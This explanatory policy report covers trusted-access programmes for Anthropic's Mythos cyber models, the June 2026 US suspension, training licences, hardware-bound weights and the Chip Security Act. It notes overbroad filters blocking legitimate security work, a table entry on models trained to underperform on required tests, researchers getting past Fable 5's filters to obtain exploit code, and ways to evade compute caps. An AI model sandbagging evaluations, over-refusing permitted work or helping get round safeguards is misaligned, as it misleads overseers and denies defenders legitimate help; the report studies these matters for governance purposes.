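Members also have to accept monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days, although some customers have an exemption. Monitoring is harder to arrange when customers use the model through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet let people review conversations that automatic filters have flagged, so most Bedrock customers can't join. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some uses, such as extortion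 and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

Other customers can benefit from Mythos without being able to instruct it. Since 21 August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which lists flaws and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because the customer can't steer the model towards writing an attack. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

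Trusted access for biology has developed more slowly than for cybersecurity. In August 2026, Anthropic was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development on its Fable models, and had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. By late November, researchers could apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.2. The cyber and biology programmes are separate, so a vetted penetration tester is still subject to the biology filters.

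### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

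The government was reacting to a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters. They had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but it says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

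Mythos came back first, on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed its release to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026) puts the number of partners at over 100. OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

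The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to watch for security risks and deal with them, tell officials about any malicious use it found, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also agreed to let government testers try significant new models and their safeguards before release.

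### How well the vetting works

A vetting programme can fail by keeping out defenders or by letting in attackers. The first failure is easier to notice because excluded defenders complain.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. After the Amazon report it added another filter, which it expected to block more requests for ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop thought this would make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. According to longform.social, Anthropic said fewer than 5 per cent of sessions fell back to the weaker model, but security researchers' early tests suggested the cyber filters were broader than Anthropic had implied. Both may be right, since most sessions have nothing to do with security and security workers would run into the filters far more often than other people.

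Anthropic warns approved members that filters may still block work their tier allows. In a letter to one member, Anthropic (2026) explains how to appeal against a mistaken block and adds that requests such as ransomware development stay blocked whatever the member's status. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the checks that banks run on customers, where unusual behaviour attracts attention. False alarms are hard to avoid under such checks because penetration testers are paid to use the same methods as criminals.

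There is much less evidence on how many attackers gain access. The most useful figure would be the number of approved accounts that a company later closed for misuse, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives that figure in its programme description. Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws, which is good evidence that real defenders used the model but isn't evidence that everyone with access was a defender. The Amazon researchers got past a filter on the public model, so their success doesn't show whether the vetting for Mythos works.

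Even with careful vetting, a developer admits more attackers as its programme grows. Suppose one applicant in 500 is an attacker with convincing documents, and the developer catches nine in ten of these attackers. Among 5,000 applicants, ten would be attackers and one would get in. With 200,000 applicants, 40 would get in. A developer can limit the damage by giving most members only the lowest tier, as Anthropic does, but Defense Access already includes its strongest models.

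### From a training licence to a user's request

Shavit suggests that a government could approve a large training run on condition that the developer follows rules on how the model is later used. A trusted-access programme would give the developer a way to comply. For example, a government might license training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid licensed developers to let unvetted people use the resulting models to find software vulnerabilities. The ban would work only if inspectors can identify the model, the licence binds the developer, the developer enforces the ban on its users, and somebody checks that it does.

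Training oversight helps most with identifying the model. Inspectors who have followed the run can record a hash of the finished weights, so both sides know what the licence covers. But the developer will train the model further and sell several versions, each with a different hash. The licence therefore has to cover everything derived from the original, including models distilled from it.

A rule also can't rely on the developer's own labels. Anthropic tested how many known flaws its models could rediscover. Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with safeguards on, found 81.3 per cent with them off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 per cent. A ban that named only Mythos would have missed the model that found more flaws. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP would need no licence, however good the model was at finding flaws.

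The government would need a new law to bind the developer, since neither the EU's AI Act nor the three American state laws require a developer to get approval before training. The closest real case is the June 2026 bargain, in which a developer accepted conditions so that it could offer its models again. It shows that a government can make a company act within hours. However, the government imposed the controls after training, without a published standard for when a filter's failure justifies a suspension, and the penalty affected every customer. A licensing law could provide for smaller penalties, such as fining the developer or suspending one tier. It could also let the government refuse the next training run, but this matters less to a developer that can improve its models without another large run.

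The developer then has to enforce the ban according to who the user is. If two users send the same code and ask for its vulnerabilities, the model answers the vetted member, while a filter blocks the other user's request. That is simple enough if the ban covers every such request, but Anthropic's own rules are looser. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets everyone use the general models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. The company usually can't tell whose code it is, and anyone can copy an open-source project and present it as their own. The law would have to either stop ordinary programmers from checking their own work with the models or include an exception that attackers could claim. It would also have to settle whether the customers of a scanner like Claude Security count as vetted.

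Filters also let some forbidden requests through. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of them, and each rewording has an independent chance of success, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting an answer. The developer therefore has to notice repeated attempts and close the account, and it needs identity checks to stop the same person from opening another.

An auditor can test much of this without reading anyone's conversations. It could open unvetted accounts and send forbidden requests. If 1 per cent of such requests get through, sending 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. It could also check the evidence in a random sample of members' applications. But it would need records to find out what approved members did. With a 30-day retention period, a yearly audit of the kind Illinois will require would miss about eleven months of the year, unless the developer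 kept flagged conversations for longer. For customers exempt from data retention, there might be no records. A licence could require longer storage, but this would reduce users' privacy.

### People the rules don't reach

Trusted access doesn't restrict people who download a model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The first, GLM-5.3, came out in August, and AISI has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable as Mythos 5. A rule that keeps unvetted people from using Mythos 5 now mostly inconveniences those who obey it. The same rule may still be worth having for Mythos 5.2, but only until downloadable models catch up.

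Approved users can also misuse what they get. A tester with permission to attack one bank may use the same tools on another, and a member with good credentials may share results with somebody who has none. Anthropic tries to limit this by requiring separate approval before a member uses the model for clients. In the managed services it approves, clients get only finished work that the member's staff have reviewed. Clients therefore can't instruct the model, though a dishonest employee could still copy an exploit.

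A trusted-access programme has the least control over the developer's own use of the model. The developer decides which employees can use the unfiltered model and for what, and it is unlikely to refuse its own requests. The reports on internal use that the three American states require depend on what the company chooses to notice. A training licence could go further by requiring the developer to log internal use and let an outside auditor see the logs. The June order did restrict internal use, but only by barring staff based on their nationality, which is a poor indicator of how they were using the model.

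### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* raises the main objection to trusted access, which is that a private company's decision about safety also decides which security firms win customers. A firm with access can find flaws its rivals can't. Security firms used to compete through talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete for access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview.

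OpenAI replies that it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants objective criteria and automatic identity checks, so that small defenders can qualify as well as large ones. Anthropic's tiers have moved in the same direction since April. Published criteria address the complaint about favouritism fairly well, at least for the lowest tier, but less well where decisions still depend on judgement. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers the risk that a government could compel access. These concerns are reasonable, but an applicant whom Anthropic rejects because of them can't appeal to an independent body and can only apply again after seven days.

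Anthropic also competes with some of its applicants. It sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, while members of its programme can't yet get approval for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Safety is a plausible reason for the restriction, since Claude Security doesn't let customers prompt Mythos either. But outsiders can't tell whether caution or commercial advantage explains how quickly Anthropic opens each product category to rivals.

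A government could take over these decisions, which would make the decision-maker accountable to voters, though only in that government's country. The US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, and in June it approved American organisations first while Glasswing's foreign partners waited. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. A statute could also give rejected applicants a right of appeal and require developers to publish how many they refuse.

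### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government may also be the customer. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, according to Wingrove and Metz, and began looking for other suppliers.

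Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

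The government's argument has some merit. An army that has built a model into its operations can't have the supplier change or withdraw it in the middle of a campaign, and voters might not want a company to overrule their elected government on defence. But a supplier that states its limits before signing a contract isn't overruling the government, because the government can buy from another company, as the Pentagon did. A company that drops its conditions for its most powerful customer also can't claim to enforce them on everyone.

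Developers can enforce trusted access because they can influence a model after delivery. This complicates a training licence, because one department treated Anthropic's control over its models as a danger in March, while another relied on that control in June to shut down two of them in an evening. A licensing law would have to specify whether its rules on use bind the state's own agencies, and who may suspend the model when an agency breaks them.

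## Tying a model's weights to approved chips

Trusted access works because the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Some customers would rather run a model on their own machines, perhaps to keep medical records on site or because they fear a government will cut off the service. Normally the developer would have to give them the weights and lose control of the model. Hardware-bound weights might avoid this. The developer hands over an encrypted file that only approved chips can decrypt and run, so copies of the file are useless on other chips.

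If this worked, a Verifier wouldn't have to find the user or trust what the user says, because the chip itself would block any use that broke the rule.

### How a chip gets the key

Suppose a hospital wants to run the example model on its own server.

1. The developer encrypts the 200-gigabyte file, sends it to the hospital and keeps the key.
2. When the server starts, each chip checks that its system software (the firmware and operating system) carries an approved signature, and won't run any other. This is called secure boot.
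3. The chip produces a short report with its identity and a hash of the software it is running, including the program that will load the model. It signs the report with a private key that the manufacturer built in and that the hospital can't read.
4. The developer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
5. If both are right, it sends the decryption key, locked so that only that chip can open it.
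6. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the approved program starts answering prompts.

Steps 3 and 4 are remote attestation, in which a machine gives someone who can't inspect it signed evidence of what it is and what software it runs. Step 6 relies on confidential computing, a set of hardware features that hide code and data from the machine's owner even while the machine is using them. Ordinary encryption protects a file only while it is stored or being sent.

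Confidential computing can also help two parties who distrust each other. Baker and colleagues explain that both can read a program's code before giving it their encrypted data, knowing that the hardware will run only that program. AISI has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

The developer can also limit how long the permission lasts. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes offline licensing, in which the chip runs only with a signed licence that it can check without contacting anyone. The licence has an expiry date and a budget in units the chip can count, such as FLOP, tokens or running time. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new one. An owner could block an order to stop, but blocking messages won't renew the licence, and the owner can't forge a new one.

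### The guarantee processor

Attestation shows which software a chip is running, but enforcing rules on a whole training run, or on every copy of a model, takes more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work.

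The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it encrypts and signs what goes out. If someone tries to open the box, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely. The guarantee processor might also require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner didn't install it.

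To count training compute, the processors attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result. If the example model trains on 1,000 chips, each chip performs about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the receipts add up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner could give a regulator a single statement that the total was below some figure, without revealing the exact number. The processors could also enforce a limit. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, they would stop this 35-day run on about day 29.

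Petrie and colleagues sketch similar rules for other parts of a model's life:

| Subject of the rule | What the guarantee processor would check | What it could enforce | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Receipts going back to the random starting weights | A limit on total FLOP | Compute smuggled in through supposed training data |
| Training data | The amount of data and its hashes | A limit on the amount, or a list of audited datasets | Proving that other data contain nothing forbidden |
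| Evaluations | Whether a required test took place, and the score | A halt to training if the test is missing or the score is too high | Models trained to do badly on the test |
| Deployment | Which model is running, with which safeguards, and which chips have received its weights | No transfer to unapproved chips; no use without the safeguards | What people do with the answers |

A developer could get around the compute limit by training several smaller networks separately and passing each question to the most suitable one. A guarantee processor could not easily detect that the networks belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to be weaker than one large model, and suggest that regulators look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

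### Reaching small deployments

Most ways of checking inference fail on small deployments, which involve few people and little power. Baker and colleagues think on-chip mechanisms and network taps might be exceptions. If all copies of a frontier model's weights stay encrypted, and only chips with such mechanisms can decrypt them, a Verifier might be able to confirm that the model remains contained and that all its uses are known.

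Petrie and colleagues make a similar argument. They expect the devices they propose to govern only the most compute-intensive AI, because determined people will always find some unmodified chips. But if the devices never release the weights of a model trained on them, nobody can run that model on unmodified chips.

Tying weights to approved chips works only if nobody ever gets an unencrypted copy, so it can't help with Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model that people have already downloaded. The developer has to encrypt the weights before the first copy leaves the training cluster. For a large model, inspectors can find that cluster, and a government could make encryption a condition of approving the run. A rule on a large training run could then control what people later do with the model, even on a single server.

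### A licence for inference but not fine-tuning

Suppose the hospital's licence lets it run the model but not fine-tune it. The hospital needs three H100s just to run the model, and those could finish the 100-million-token fine-tuning job in about 14 hours, so the chips themselves have to prevent fine-tuning.

The easy way is to approve a single program. The developer writes software that accepts and returns text but cannot change the weights, and releases the key only to chips running exactly that software. The chips only have to compare hashes, not recognise fine-tuning. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign such combinations of a model and its safeguards as safe.

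But the hospital then can't adapt the program, and each bug fix needs a new approval.

If the hospital may run its own code, the chip has to work out what that code does, which is hard because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The chip would have to recognise the licensed weights even if the program had shuffled or rescaled them. It would also have to detect whether the program was calculating improvements to them, even if it saved those improvements in a small add-on and left the original weights untouched. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably identify the code, model and data when the owner is trying to disguise them, even if the system software is trustworthy.

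A ban on the backward pass wouldn't prevent all fine-tuning, because some methods work without it. They change the weights slightly at random, run the model to see whether its answers improve, and keep the changes that help. The chip performs much the same operations in each trial as it does during inference, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Even with a fixed program, the hospital could put new information into its prompts, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. It could also distill the model into another one on ordinary chips. A token budget small enough to prevent distillation would also prevent ordinary business use. At 2,000 tokens each, the Shanghai researchers' training examples from o1 come to about 21 million tokens. Airbnb's Qwen model would process more than that every day at 300 tokens per exchange.

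Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chip also cannot determine what a permitted answer will be used for. A rule on who may search for software flaws would therefore still require someone to vet the users.

### What current chips can do

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that developers can protect weights on current hardware, without chips designed for governance. It cites DistilLock, which runs a company's model inside a protected area of the user's device. The user can train a smaller model on the company model's answers but can't see that model's weights. According to Baker and colleagues, NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced some form of confidential computing for AI chips.

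When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, however, confidential computing didn't yet work across several graphics chips, though NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would support this. The example model fits on one H100 only if the developer compresses it to about half a byte per parameter, or 50 gigabytes in total.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a less optimistic assessment of using such features to enforce rules. It lists attestation strong enough for governance, flexible guarantees, hardware off-switches and chip-enforced licences as tools that still need research and development. This is consistent with the finding that weights can be protected today, because keeping a file from an ordinary thief is much easier than enforcing a rule against the machine's owner.

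#### Owners with physical access

Companies mostly use confidential computing to keep their data private from the cloud company whose machines they rent. With hardware-bound weights, the likely attacker owns the chip, can keep it in a laboratory for months and can buy another if it breaks.

Such features have a poor record so far. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. They also found that NVIDIA's AI chips lacked a region devoted only to security, and that the company didn't pay outsiders who reported flaws. The iPhone gives some reason for hope. People used to break its secure boot regularly, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

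The lock on a model's weights has to be stronger than the logging in Shavit's inspection scheme. In that scheme, a seal that shows damage is useful even if it doesn't keep anyone out, because signs of tampering expose the chip's owner. With hardware-bound weights, an inspector who finds a broken seal a month later may be too late, because the owner could already have published the weights, allowing anyone to run the model on other chips. If 1,000 owners hold approved chips and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of extracting the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

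The chip's maker may also be untrustworthy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could add a hidden circuit during design or swap part of the chip during packaging.

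Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. Early versions might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras. That could work in a guarded data centre, but not in a building guarded only by its owner.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing two simpler tools, offline licensing and fixed sets, at the same time. A chip in a fixed set can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in that set, so an owner can't combine many small clusters into one large enough for a forbidden training run.

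#### Older chips

None of the roughly 20 million AI chips already sold has a guarantee processor, so these chips leave the same gap in rules on training as they do in Shavit's scheme. They matter less for hardware-bound weights, because the model's developer can refuse to send them the key.

The arrangement is still harder to sell to customers who own old chips, because they would have to buy new hardware to run a locked model but could run an open-weight model of similar ability on what they have. Petrie and colleagues therefore want designs that companies can add to existing chips and servers where possible.

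### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to this idea, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips rather than what they run. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

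By 9 December the House had added the bill to its final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The committee's text would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. It leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, which could settle for periodic visits by auditors. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. The strictest option is a location signal. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond,

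greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's private key to another machine.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this. It already sells monitoring software that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in, but it wouldn't tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

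In the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to impose the first requirements. It would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the bill becomes law in December 2026, they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The requirements would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not to those in American data centres.

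A developer could use a location check as one more test before releasing a decryption key. But the proposed Chip Security Act doesn't require chips to enforce any rule on AI, and its supporters present this as an advantage. CAIS Action Fund's reply to critics, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause from an earlier version of the bill that rules out requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location features could give attackers a new way to compromise chips. This concern is stronger for the guarantee processor, which can read everything that enters and leaves a chip and may be able to stop it.

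### Who controls the rules

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over what people do with the chips. A government needs police, inspectors and courts to enforce an ordinary ban, and these cost money and sometimes refuse to cooperate. If every chip needs a licence, the government only has to stop renewing licences. The American order of June 2026 cut off customers of Anthropic's service. With licensed chips, a similar order could also have stopped copies of a model that foreign hospitals were running in their own buildings.

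Their main reply is that chips could accept a new rule only if several major states sign it. Suppose there are n states and k of them must sign:

states that can block a new rule = n − k + 1

If a new rule needs signatures from four of five states, no state can impose one alone and any two can block it, which protects well against bad rules. But if renewing the chips' licences also takes four signatures, any two states can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues mention an alternative in which a licence from any one state is enough. This makes a shutdown much harder, but it lets each state license its own forbidden projects.

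They also suggest a permanent set of basic permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had approved in advance. But because these permissions would be permanent, the authorities might be unable to withdraw an approved model that later turned out to be dangerous.

Requiring several states to agree protects the states from one another more than it protects their citizens. If all five governments wanted to stop people from using AI to criticise officials, they could sign that rule as easily as a limit on training compute. David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, wanted the first set of rules to restrict what later sets could contain. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible in early versions, and see little guarantee that those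 in power would agree to it.

Chips could instead report what they do without blocking anything, which would give governments no new means of coercion. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the Prover issues licences from a few of its own chips while the Verifier monitors all communication with them. The Verifier would then know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. This is suited to monitoring a government that has something to lose if other states catch it cheating. It would do little against a criminal with a stolen server, who could keep using the chips unless they were blocked from running.
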